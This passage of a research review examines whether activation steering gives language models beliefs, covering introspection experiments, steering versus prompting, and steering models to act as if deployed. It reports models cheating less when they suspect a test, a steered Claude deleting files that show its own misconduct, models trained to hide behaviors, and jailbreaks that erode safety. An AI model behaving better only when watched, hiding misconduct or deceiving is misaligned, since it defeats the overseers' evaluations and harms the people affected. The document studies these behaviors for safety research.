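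Within a single pass through the layers, steering can have little lasting effect. Shih and colleagues used function vectors, which are averages of attention-head outputs from prompts that demonstrate a task, such as translating English into Spanish. They added a vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one. When they subtracted it early, its task-specific effect disappeared. The effect survived only when they subtracted the vector late in the network, at depths where unrelated vectors of the same size also began to change the answer. They therefore found no sign that the model had quickly turned the added vector into a state that could persist without it. The two vectors they examined most closely were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical change that a correct prompt makes at the same place, and they had almost no effect when scaled down to that size.

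Their more precise edits lasted longer. In a model trained to update a hidden value step by step, they reversed the value at one token without changing the visible text. In one version of the task, the model followed the altered value in about 86 percent of cases at each of the next three steps. The effect was less persistent in a second version. An edit can therefore outlast the intervention when it changes something the model goes on to use. However, once the model has written down the next step, the text can also carry the effect.

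Evidence is mixed on how much of steering's effect lasts from one token to the next. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports that altering one token had only a limited effect on the model's internal state at the next step, and recommends repeating the intervention throughout the reply. But in Yang and Jia's retraction experiments, steering only one token was enough to make the model reverse its verdict over the following words. Copying the altered vectors from that token into an unsteered run had much the same effect, so the stored results carried the effect, at least in that setting. In Zhu and Zhu's prefix steering, either the stored results or the generated text could have carried it.

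*VERS* (2026) adds a vector at about 36 paragraph breaks in a single answer to suppress expressions of doubt. The vector removed 99 to 100 percent of the detected doubt at every position, up to the fiftieth paragraph. This doesn't show that the confidence lasts, because the model received the vector again before each paragraph. To test for a lasting effect, the researchers ran each finished answer through the model twice, once with the vector at those breaks and once without it. Only about 1 percent of tokens come directly after a steered break. Because the text is identical in both runs, any difference at the other tokens must come from altered activations earlier in the answer. Researchers could use the same method on an argument about a disputed claim.

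The coin-toss experiment by Li, Wu and colleagues is still the closest thing to a removal test with contrary evidence. The effect of a single push lasted through a neutral passage, but new tosses mostly erased it in the two smaller models. This suggests that a steered claim in such a model might last through a change of subject but not through an argument that brings new facts. Qwen3.8-27B kept the steered prediction after the new tosses, so it might also keep a steered claim after such an argument.

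If a model abandons a claim when the steering vector is turned off, it could still have believed the claim while the vector was on. Similarly, a conviction produced by brain stimulation could be a belief even if it ended when the stimulation did.

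## Whether models notice and resist steering

If a steered model notices that its own claim is false, that would suggest it is pretending, since people who pretend normally know it and people with a false belief see nothing wrong with it. But a model might notice that something has interfered with its thinking and still believe the claim. Suppose a doctor tells the woman who thinks she locked her front door that brain stimulation can cause such convictions. She may agree that stimulation could have caused hers and still feel certain that the door is locked. Research on whether models notice steering is mostly about interference, so a model that reports a steering vector isn't necessarily pretending.

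### Reporting an injected thought

Jack Lindsey ran the best-known experiments of this kind on Anthropic's Claude models. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), he told a model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. While the model answered, he added a vector for a single concept to its activations, which he called concept injection. To make the vector for "bread", for example, he recorded the activations just before the model's reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for the same prompt with other words.

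When Lindsey injected a vector made from text in capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it noticed what seemed to be an injected thought, and connected it with loudness or shouting. Claude reported the injection before it mentioned shouting, so it could not have inferred it from its own words about shouting. With 50 randomly chosen words, Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without a vector, none of the publicly available Claude models claimed to detect one.

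Opus 4.1 usually failed to recognize the injection even though Lindsey had told it what to look for. When he asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", 2 replies out of 50 suggested that it had. In most steering experiments nobody tells the model that a vector might be present, so we should expect it to report one very rarely.

### Whether the reports are genuine

A vector might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. To check this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with no, and it didn't say yes any more often. *Introspection or entropy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this control could miss a general bias toward yes. Suppose a vector adds 4 to the log odds of "yes" whatever the question. If the log odds for "Is the Earth flat?" start at −10, the probability of "yes" rises from about 0.005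 percent to 0.25 percent, which is too small a change to notice. If the log odds for the question about injected thoughts start at −2, the probability rises from 12 to 88 percent.

The post therefore compares changes in log odds, using 14 open-weight models. On average, vectors moved the answer about injection no more than they moved answers to factual questions, though individual models differed widely in both directions. When the question named a concept, injecting that concept didn't reliably produce more "yes" answers than injecting an unrelated one. The vectors mostly seemed to make the models less sure of the answers they would otherwise have given. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) likewise warns that, in small models, a general shift toward "yes" can look like detection.

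This can't easily explain all the results in larger models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 54 percent of its coherent replies and Llama in 32 percent. Neither did so in the trials without a vector. The vectors also produced some false reports about other things. At one setting, Qwen said 29 percent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16 percent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. But at the layers where Lederman and Mahowald thought detection was genuine, these false reports were less common than reports of an injection.

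The models were much worse at naming the concept. When Qwen named the wrong one, it said "apple" three times out of four. Stopping the vector before the reply began hardly changed how often Qwen reported an injection, but for injections at later layers, Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual without identifying it, and then guess. They compare this to the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's theory that people make up explanations for mental processes they can't observe.

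*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama-3.1-405B* describes another attempt on the same model, with no successes in 400 trials. To succeed, the model had to detect the injection at once, name the concept and remain coherent, which is a stricter standard than detection alone. The concept didn't appear in the replies at low strengths, and the replies were nonsense at high strengths. The test covered only two concepts and used a compressed version of the model.

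Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, ruled out that the vector was directly pushing the model to say yes. They applied it while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed an earlier exchange, then switched it off before asking about it, so only the stored activations could carry its effect. At first the model almost always said no. When the researchers added a document explaining how a model could have access to its earlier states, the probability of "yes" was 39.9 percent after an injection and 0.8 percent without one. The probability of "yes" hardly changed for obvious factual questions, but it changed by up to 26 percentage points for questions the model found confusing, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Some of the effect may therefore come from uncertainty. The document also made detection less accurate in Llama-3.3-70B, so it doesn't help every model.

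Even in Qwen, readings from late layers favored "yes" much more strongly than the final answer did. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, may have found the reason in a different model, Gemma 3 27B. Some of its features produce a default "no" to the question about injected thoughts, and others respond to many different injected vectors and suppress that default. Removing a direction associated with refusing requests raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and false alarms from zero to 7.3 percent. Training had apparently taught the model to deny having such states. A model may therefore register the vector and still answer that it notices nothing, so its denial is weak evidence that it resembles a believer.

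### Putting a word in the model's mouth

Lindsey also tested whether models can tell if they meant to say something. He showed Claude a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its answer. Then he asked whether it had meant to say that word. Opus 4.1 usually said the word was an accident. When Lindsey injected the concept of bread into the activations before the answer, the model was more likely to say it had meant the word, and it made up a reason why the word had come to mind. In one case, the reason was so strange that the model retracted it.

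Injecting a random concept was less effective at making the model agree that it had meant to say "bread". Injecting "bread" only after the word, while the model was reading the follow-up question, was also less effective. The vector was therefore doing more than making the model agree. The model seems to have compared the word with some trace of what it had been about to say.

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found more direct evidence of such a comparison in Llama-3.1-70B. They asked the model to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but began its reply with "Haggis is". After the model answered, they asked whether someone else had written the beginning. It usually said correctly that someone had. The researchers then replaced the stored activations for the user's message with those from a request to describe haggis. In all five subject areas they tested,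 the model then usually accepted the planted words as its own. The same replacement could also make the model deny choosing a topic that it had chosen itself.

The replacement worked even when the researchers made it after the model had finished its answer. This suggests that the model doesn't check whether the words were its own until someone asks.

The model that accepts "bread" is probably the clearest case here of steering producing something like a false belief. It is wrong about its own earlier state and gives no sign of noticing a problem, and nobody asked it to pretend. If the earlier activations are its only record of what it meant to say, then it is mistaken rather than pretending when it relies on an altered record. But the mistake is only about where a word came from, and the same method might not work on a claim about the world that the model could check against what it learned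 in training.

Whether a model notices a vector also depends on the layer where the experimenter injects it and the question they ask. Opus 4.1 was best at reporting injected thoughts when Lindsey injected them about two thirds of the way through its layers. Injections there had no effect on whether it accepted the planted word. Injections only slightly past the middle had the most effect on that. So the same model can report one vector as foreign and treat the effect of another as its own intention.

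### Returning to the question with the vector on

Models sometimes object to the effects of steering without being asked about it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain, for example, how to calculate a probability, while steering them toward unrelated topics. They took their vectors from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into many features, each ideally responding to one recognizable topic or pattern. They applied the vector at every token of the reply.

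In one example, researchers steered Llama-3.3-70B toward the topic of body positions. Its explanation of probability began with standing, sitting and lying down, but then it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. The second explanation was mostly about probability, although it included an irrelevant law from optics. Another language model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75.

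Llama-3.3-70B restarted its answer in only 7.4 percent of steered replies, and in about half of these the last attempt was better than the first. McKenzie and colleagues call the resulting 3.8 percent success rate the rate of endogenous steering resistance. It was below 1 percent for four smaller models from the Llama and Gemma families. These figures exclude replies that returned to the question without an explicit restart. Without steering, the models never restarted in 7,892 trials.

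To look for the cause, the researchers compared replies that matched their questions with replies shuffled among the questions, and found 26 features whose activity differed between the two. Setting these features to zero during steering cut the share of replies with a restart by a quarter, from 7.4 to 5.5 percent. Removing random features of similar activity and size produced no such drop. The 26 features therefore contribute to self-correction, but most restarts still happened without them. Some of the features also seem to be involved in repairing text in general rather than in detecting a change of topic.

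In a further control, the researchers gave Llama the off-topic openings of steered replies as the start of its own answer, without the steering vector. It restarted in 7 to 13.5 percent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the steered model in a matched comparison. Its restarts succeeded about 95 percent of the time, while the steered model's succeeded about half the time. Reading the off-topic text is therefore enough to prompt a restart, so the model needn't detect anything unusual in its activations. The vector also seems to make correction harder.

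The model's reading of its own text explains less of what happens after the restart. The researchers scored how relevant steered replies were after three kinds of opening.

| Text before the scored part of the reply | Relevance score |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7 |
| On-topic text written without steering | 30.4 |
| The steered model's own correction | 54.5 |

On-topic text helped the model stay on topic, but its own correction helped about twice as much, perhaps because phrases such as "I made a mistake" are a stronger cue than ordinary text on the right subject. Some internal process may also be counteracting the vector, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

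In either case, the model could still use the user's question, which stayed in the prompt while the vector was on. Adding an instruction to stop and get back on track after going off topic raised the share of replies with a restart to 31.7 percent. So the vector changed what the model wrote about without erasing what the user asked for, much as a person playing a game still knows the real facts.

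The comparison with pretense is limited, though, because the vectors were for topics and not for claims. Lying down is clearly off topic in an explanation of probability, but a wrong birthplace fits an answer about birthplaces, so the model would have to recognize the error from what it knows. In Yang and Jia's experiments, models steered with a vector that pointed toward "correct" almost stopped taking back wrong answers that they could identify as wrong elsewhere. So a vector that affects how a model assesses its answer may prevent the correction that an off-topic vector would prompt.

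### Training a model to detect vectors

Models can learn to detect steering much more reliably than they do by default. Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven models to report whether an experimenter had injected a vector and which concept it represented. They trained the models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5 percent of the injections and named 71.2 percent of the concepts. None of the seven reported a vector when there wasn't one.

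The models learned a fairly specific skill. The training used difference-of-means vectors, and Gemma 2 9B also detected many vectors from other methods if they pointed in similar directions, but fewer than 10 percent of those that pointed elsewhere, even when they were just as long. This is almost the opposite of what Lederman and Mahowald found in untrained models, which detected that something was unusual but could seldom name it. High detection rates after training are therefore weak evidence of what an ordinary model notices. Before training, the seven models detected at most about 8 percent of the injections.

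Rivera and Africa then tested whether detecting steering helps a model resist it. They used 150 factual questions and made vectors that pushed models toward a particular wrong answer.

| Model | Detected injections, before → after training | Gave the targeted wrong answer, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% → 91% | 14% → 40% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 8% → 96% | 21% → 35% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0% → 50% | 33% → 46% |
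| Llama 3 8B | 8% → 43% | 33% → 43% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1% → 86% | 24% → 29% |

Every model gave the targeted wrong answer more often after training. Strong vectors often reduced the original models to nonsense, which doesn't count as the wrong answer, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave it. The increase therefore doesn't show that awareness makes models easier to steer. The training also did general damage. Gemma's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 83 to 13 percent, and Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23 percent of harmful requests without any steering, up from 1 percent. Still, there is no sign that learning to detect vectors protected the models from them.

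Noticing interference and resisting it are also largely separate when the interference is in the text. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, planted opinions in models' replies and found almost no correlation (0.08) between whether a model recognized the planted text and whether it returned to its usual opinion.

The rate of wrong answers doesn't show whether a trained model detected the vector while answering. If models check for a vector only when asked, as they seem to in G. and Lindsey's experiment, detection may have had no chance to affect the answer. In a better test, the model would first report whether it detects a vector and then answer the question, taking that report into account. A model that reported the vector and gave the right answer would still have access to the fact, as a pretender does. A model that reported the vector and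 kept defending the wrong answer would be more like the woman who knows about the stimulation and is still sure that she locked the door.

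## What steering can and cannot instill, compared with prompting

A belief can be stated in a sentence, such as "bakers use 450°F." Most steering vectors represent something much broader, such as callousness, sadness or truthfulness in general. Rivera and Africa did make vectors for particular wrong answers, but most of the time those vectors failed to produce the intended answer.

It's hard to build a claim out of vectors for single concepts. Adding vectors for "dog", "bite" and "man" gives the same total in any order, so the sum can't distinguish a dog that bit a man from a man who bit a dog. A vector made by contrasting texts that assert a whole claim with texts that deny it avoids this problem, but it still leaves out the reasons and background that a prompt can supply.

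### Personalities and biographies

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B, ranging from double spacing to impersonating Albert Einstein. For each behavior, they wrote five prompts that called for it and five that called for its opposite or for neutral replies. They combined each prompt with 20 questions and used the difference between the two sets' mean activations at layer 15 as the steering vector. To test prompting, they told the model who or what to be. GPT-4.1 scored from 0 to 100 how well the replies showed the behavior.

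| Type of behavior | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as neuroticism | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behavior, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering shifts a model's dispositions but doesn't give it knowledge. They say a vector can easily make a model sound anxious, but a "Marie Curie vector" doesn't lead it to produce facts such as her discovery of radium unless the context already contains them.

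The scores fit this explanation but don't establish it. Llama learned about Curie in training, so a vector would only have to get the model to retrieve the facts, not supply them. A prompt does this with her name, which attention heads can return to at any point. Lack of knowledge also doesn't easily explain why steering did so much worse at imitating pirates, which takes little more than a vocabulary, or why it often failed at writing in capital letters. A vector may have trouble with any behavior that requires several things to fit together. Bas and Novak also steered at only one layer, and they note that other layers might suit the harder targets better.

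Even for personality, where steering had a good result, it made replies less relevant and less coherent than prompting did, which doesn't usually happen when a person acquires a new belief. Averaged over all trials, steered replies scored 44.0 for relevance to the question, compared with roughly 80 for prompted ones, and 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88.

Better vectors do less damage, but the division between traits and content remains. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) starts from a difference of means and removes the parts along which other concepts varied more than the target did. Its results for Gemma-2-9B are below, with topics scored from 0 to 2 and the rest from 0 to 100.

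| Target | No intervention | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | 0.17 | 0.84 | 1.03 |
| Personality traits | 60.7 | 82.4 | 70.4 |
| Emotions | 23.2 | 89.4 | 76.7 |
| Truthfulness | 79.5 | 92.2 | 71.9 |

Prompting also did better than steering on topics and worse on the other three in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, though only half a point worse on personality in Qwen. The setup gave steering some advantage, because the researchers tuned the vectors separately for each concept but used only a short instruction as the prompt.

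### AxBench and later methods

The best-known comparison of this kind is by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, who tested 500 concepts on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The model has to work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its replies to ordinary instructions. A language model gives each reply 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept ($C$), for relevance to the instruction ($I$) and for fluency ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

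$$S = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F},$$

or zero if any of the three is zero. A fluent reply that is full of the bridge but only loosely related to the instruction gets 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. If it ignores the instruction completely, it gets nothing.

Prompting averaged 0.894 and difference-of-means vectors 0.239. The best steering method, which trains a single direction both to detect the concept and to produce it, reached 0.543. Three forms of fine-tuning scored between 0.615 and 0.741.

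The same directions were much better for reading concepts than for producing them. Wu and colleagues measured detection with the same kind of ranking score that Cox and colleagues used for their probes, where guessing scores 0.5. Linear probes scored 0.940, slightly better than asking a language model directly, but only 0.098 out of 2 when used as steering vectors. Similarly, a representation could meet Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy criterion for beliefs without meeting their use criterion.

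Features from sparse autoencoders also did badly, scoring 0.165. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) attributes the low score to how Wu and colleagues chose the features. Selecting features by their effect on the output nearly tripled the score.

Some later steering methods score higher than prompting on AxBench. For the larger Gemma model, with steering applied at layer 20, Heyman and Vandeputte report a score of 1.075 for prompting and 1.120 for their own method, which trains steering to imitate prompts. HyperSteer, which trains a second network to turn a written description into a steering vector, scored 1.091. Because HyperSteer takes text as input, an experimenter could give it a complete claim, although AxBench tests only concepts.

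A broader test in October 2026, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), was less favorable to steering. It compared 23 methods on the same two models, using 15 measures that included mathematics, general knowledge and safety. Any steering method that expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting also did more damage. When the instructions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, steering often expressed the concept as well as before, but the replies became less relevant and less fluent. Whether steering now beats prompting therefore depends on how much side effects matter.

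These scores measure what a model mentions, and a model that brings up the Golden Gate Bridge in a recipe may not have changed any of its beliefs.

### Backfiring and spillover

If a vector instilled a belief, it should shift answers in the same direction wherever the belief is relevant. In multiple-choice tests by Braun and colleagues, vectors shifted answers in the opposite direction to the one intended on about a third of questions on average, with rates ranging from 3 percent on some datasets to 50 percent on others.

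Braun and colleagues also built vectors from seven different prompt formats. The vectors performed about equally well on average, but the cosine similarity between them ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. Very different directions can therefore push a model toward the same answers, so it is risky to treat any one of them as the model's representation of a belief.

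Researchers can partly predict where a vector will work. Braun and colleagues found that steering was more reliable when the two contrasting sets of activations overlapped little along the vector. Bas and Novak found almost no relationship between steering success and the raw distance between the two sets' averages (a correlation of −0.045), but two averages can be far apart while the individual activations still overlap.

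A vector can also change related behavior that the experimenter meant to leave alone. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, studied over-refusal, where a model rejects harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They steered four models toward answering such requests. To protect the models' safety, they built the vectors partly from examples of refusing harmful requests. They then tested the models on harmful requests, both alone and with jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a model's safeguards. The table shows the results of difference-of-means steering in Llama-3.1-8B, on scales from 0 to 1.

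| Measure | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Answering harmless requests that sound dangerous | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Safety on harmful requests | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Safety on harmful requests with a jailbreak prompt | 0.55 | 0.27 |

Safety under jailbreak prompts fell in all four models with all five steering methods, by 0.05 to 0.30. Goyal and Daumé found that these prompts move the activations for a harmful request toward those for harmless requests, where the steering vector makes the model more likely to comply.

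Learning that prop knives are harmless is no reason to help with a disguised request for a bomb, so the vector seems to have made the models more willing to comply rather than better informed. It could instead have made them judge requests in general to be less harmful, which would be a change of belief, though a bad one. Asking the steered models to rate how dangerous each request is would help distinguish these explanations.

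### The moment before acting

A vector's effect also depends on when the experimenter records the activations. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) compared sources for vectors that made models mention a topic, adopt a style, refuse requests or give nonsensical answers. For an emoji-filled style, for example, the source could be an instruction to use emojis followed by a question, an answer that already contained emojis, or both. They recorded activations either at the last token or as an average over all tokens. The table gives the average success rate in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, counting only readable replies.

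| Source text | Last token | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Instruction, question and answer | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer only | 21.6% | 19.8% |

Steering vectors made only from emoji-filled answers worked poorly. Those recorded at the last token before an answer worked best. Adding the answer and then recording the new last token cut the success rate almost in half, even though the instruction was still in the text. Ye and colleagues conclude that the most useful activations come from just before a model produces the behavior.

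They give the same explanation for why averaging over a prompt and its answer works well. Partway through an answer full of emojis, the model is usually about to write more. To separate being about to show a behavior from having already shown it, they tested 16 tasks where the behavior ends with the answer, such as giving "small" as the opposite of "big". Vectors from just before the answer worked far better than vectors from text that included it.

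They also took the vectors from prompts with answers and removed whatever lay along the direction they had found just before the behavior. If $v$ is the steering vector and $u$ is that direction, the result is

$$v' = v - \frac{v \cdot u}{\lVert u \rVert^2}\,u.$$

For example, removing the component of $v = (3, 4)$ along $u = (1, 0)$ leaves (0, 4). The success rate fell from 52.1 to 30.5 percent in Gemma, from 52.7 to 33.4 percent in Qwen and from 23.1 to 14.9 percent in Llama. So a good part of these vectors' effect came from what the model was about to do.

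Luikham's deception vector also came from activations just before a reply, so it seems more likely to encode a readiness to fabricate than a belief that the vehicle completed its delivery without help.

This is reasonable evidence that vectors built in the usual way change what a model is about to do more than what it believes. But Ye and colleagues scored only behavior and didn't try to instill a claim. Activations that prepare a behavior are unsurprisingly good at reproducing it. Beliefs also influence what anyone is about to say, so an activation recorded just before an answer could contain both the belief and the preparation to answer.

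Some evidence points the other way. Yang and Jia built their vector from quiz answers already in the text, and it controlled whether models later took an answer back. Activations recorded after an answer may therefore carry an assessment of it, which is closer to belief. Braun and colleagues recorded the activation at the answer in some formats and just before it in others, and neither was clearly better. Their test needed only a one-token answer, so the timing may matter more for longer replies.

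### An honesty vector that transfers

At least one honesty vector works in situations very different from those used to build it, which a vector that captured only the preparation for one kind of reply shouldn't do. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, built it from 50 scenarios in which the model has made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a program, and a user asks about it. The prompts came in pairs that differed only in a final instruction, either to report the mistake truthfully or to deflect. The researchers trained a logistic regression on activations averaged over the replies, then used its direction to steer Llama-3.3-70B in settings unrelated to admitting mistakes.

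| Setting | Measure | No steering | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASK, a test that pushes models to lie about facts they know | Honesty score | 53.6% | 81.2% |
| *Among Us*, a game in which impostors deceive the other players | Games the other players won | 49% | 95% |
| AuditBench, with models trained to hide a behavior | Hidden behaviors an investigator found | about 40% | about 85% |
| Emergent misalignment after training on risky financial advice | Honesty score on MASK | 46.2% | 79.4% |

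In the last two settings, the researchers applied the vector from the original model to versions that had since been trained further. The MASK result also held in Qwen3.6-27B.

Some of the change in the game could come from impostors simply playing badly. The method behind the 95 percent figure shifts a token's activation to a fixed target whenever it falls on the dishonest side of a boundary. At the strength chosen for honesty, this made Llama's replies to ordinary requests much worse. A judge preferred them to the unsteered model's replies only about 9 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. A gentler method moves each activation in proportion to its distance from the boundary. The judge preferred its replies about 42 percent of the time, and it still raised the other players' wins to 80 percent and the MASK score to 75.5 percent. So general damage probably doesn't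 explain most of the improvement.

Such broad transfer suggests that the vector encodes a general trait rather than belief in a particular claim. It contains nothing about who the impostor is or what behavior a model is hiding, so the model has to get those facts from the context or its training. Honesty steering changes whether the model reports those facts, so it works only if the model has kept an accurate record of them while lying.

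A sufficiently general belief could transfer just as widely. The vector might convince the model that the user wants the truth, or that lies will be found out, and either belief would make it more honest in all four settings. Researchers have tried to directly steer another general belief, about whether the model is being tested. A simple check would be to ask a steered model how likely a lie is to be discovered. The results for emergent misalignment suggest that the effect was at least fairly specific to honesty. Steering raised the misaligned model's honesty score above the original model's 56.3 percent, but the same steering reduced its misaligned replies only from 40.7 to 24.2 percent.

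## Whether steering can make a model believe it is not being tested

Language models often recognize a test, and some behave better when they do. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a quick, tentative study, ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat on a task. The model cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line had hardly any effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it.

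Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. It makes good test results hard to trust. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organization that tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, couldn't rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained the model's low rate of deception. One response is to steer a model away from suspecting a test and see whether it still behaves well. But the result means little if the steering vector only stops the model from mentioning the test, since the model may still recognize the test and behave well because of it.

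### A vector from before the training

Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, tried this on a model they had trained to behave differently during tests. The behavior they chose, writing type hints, is harmless and easy to count. Type hints are optional notes in Python code that specify what kind of data each part of a program handles. They first trained the model on two sets of documents about itself. One described it as writing type hints during tests but not in deployment, meaning ordinary use, and the other described a particular cue as always indicating a test. They then used expert iteration, which means sampling a model's answers and training it on the ones that show the desired behavior. The finished model wrote type hints more often in tests than in deployment.

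Hua and colleagues made the steering vector from the original model, before this training. When they steered the trained model toward deployment, it behaved during tests as it would in ordinary use. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, reused 16 pairs of contrasting prompts from Hua and colleagues' work. In one pair, for example, the model reads that it is talking to a real user in one prompt and to an AI evaluator in the other.

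The vector was made from the original model, which had no habit of writing type hints only in tests, so the vector can't contain that habit. It contains some difference between talking to a user and talking to an evaluator. The trained habit depends on whether the model believes it is being tested, so the simplest way for the vector to affect the habit is to change that belief. A vector made after the training would be much weaker evidence because it might include a readiness to write type hints. Vectors recorded before a reply often capture what a model is about to do.

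The vector could still affect the code in another way. Evaluators may care more about tidy programs than casual users do, so steering away from evaluators might reduce type hints even in the original model. Steering the original model as a control would detect this. The vector might also select a more relaxed character who is less careful about everything, including code.

Another possibility is that the vector only stops the model from writing that it is being tested. If the trained model adds type hints because it has written this, suppressing the remark would reduce the type hints too, even if the model still had the information that it was in a test. We can only rule this out with cases where the model writes type hints without mentioning a test.

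The argument also doesn't distinguish belief from acceptance. The cook might agree to work as if the inspector weren't there, and do it well, while still knowing she is there. A steered model that acts as if it were deployed could be doing something similar.

### Silence and conduct in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a larger experiment of this kind, which Anthropic ran before releasing the model. The researchers steered against 14 vectors that might be related to evaluation awareness, one at a time and at every token. Four of the vectors came from contrasting prompts, such as one that introduces a fictional scenario and one that introduces a real one. The other ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream".

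The main test used 100 honeypots, scenarios where a model can do something wrong and apparently get away with it. All the vectors made the model mention testing less often. Some also led it to take harmful actions, in at most 8 or 9 percent of scenarios. Ten random features of the same strength reduced the mentions less and produced no harmful actions, so the results weren't due only to disturbing the model. In two other tests, steering had less effect on the model's behavior.

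| Test | Mentioned testing, no steering | Harmful actions, no steering | Harmful actions, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the vector |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Without steering, the older Claude Sonnet 4 took harmful actions in about 11 percent of the honeypots and over 40 percent of the sabotage scenarios. So Sonnet 4.5's better behavior can't be only an act for testers, unless the vectors left much of its awareness of being tested intact. They may have, since some vectors made the model mention testing less without changing its behavior. Anthropic suggests that some features may be tied to mentioning a test and others to recognizing one.

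In one honeypot, the model had the chance to delete files that showed its own misconduct. Without steering, it refused and didn't mention a test. When steered against a vector for "testing" as opposed to "conversation", it did its routine work and then deleted the files. Suppressing talk of testing can't explain this change, because the original reply contained none. But the steered model also didn't reason about whether deleting the files was right, which was unusual even for replies in which the model misbehaved. It may have started taking every available action without considering the ethics, or the vector may have damaged its reasoning.

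A change of belief doesn't obviously explain harmful behavior. In another scenario, the model manages a mine that is poisoning the water of nearby villages. Without steering, the model said this looked like a test and declined to play the role. When steered against the "fake or suspicious content" feature, it reported 47 poisoned patients and called the harm to the villagers a manageable trade-off. If the model now believed the villagers were real, it had more reason to protect them. The new belief could make its behavior worse only if its good behavior had depended on suspecting a test. It might have been trying to impress the testers, or, as Anthropic suggests, thinking about a test may have reminded it of its ethical principles.

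The vector could also have changed the model's character. None of the contrasting prompts mentioned good or bad behavior, so the vectors are less likely to have contained a direction for ethics. But making a model less suspicious of content may in itself make it easier to lead into bad behavior. In longer conversations with an automated auditor, the steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios, and it didn't pursue harmful goals of its own. In one conversation, it used private data after noting that this violated policy, which shows that it still knew the rule.

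In conversations where the model talked less about being tested, it also tended to show more worrying behavior. The model may recognize tests internally, and that recognition may both lead it to mention them and restrain its behavior. Another explanation is that mentioning tests is itself what restrains the model. In that case, a steering vector that only stopped the model from mentioning tests could make it behave worse without changing whether it believed it was being tested.

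Most of this evidence comes from steering, so the researchers also checked whether the features mattered in ordinary behavior. They took 1,000 unsteered replies from an earlier version of the model, which misbehaved slightly more often. Among replies that didn't mention a test, the features' activity predicted which ones were harmful only slightly better than chance. Steering against the vectors increased harmful actions more in this earlier version than in the final one, so some of the improvement during training seems independent of evaluation awareness.

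### Later Claude models

Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the results, steering made the model cooperate more with misuse and harmful system prompts but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Similarly, steering had increased compliance more than scheming in Sonnet 4.5. In Claude Opus 4.7, however, the same kind of steering increased deception more than it had in earlier models.

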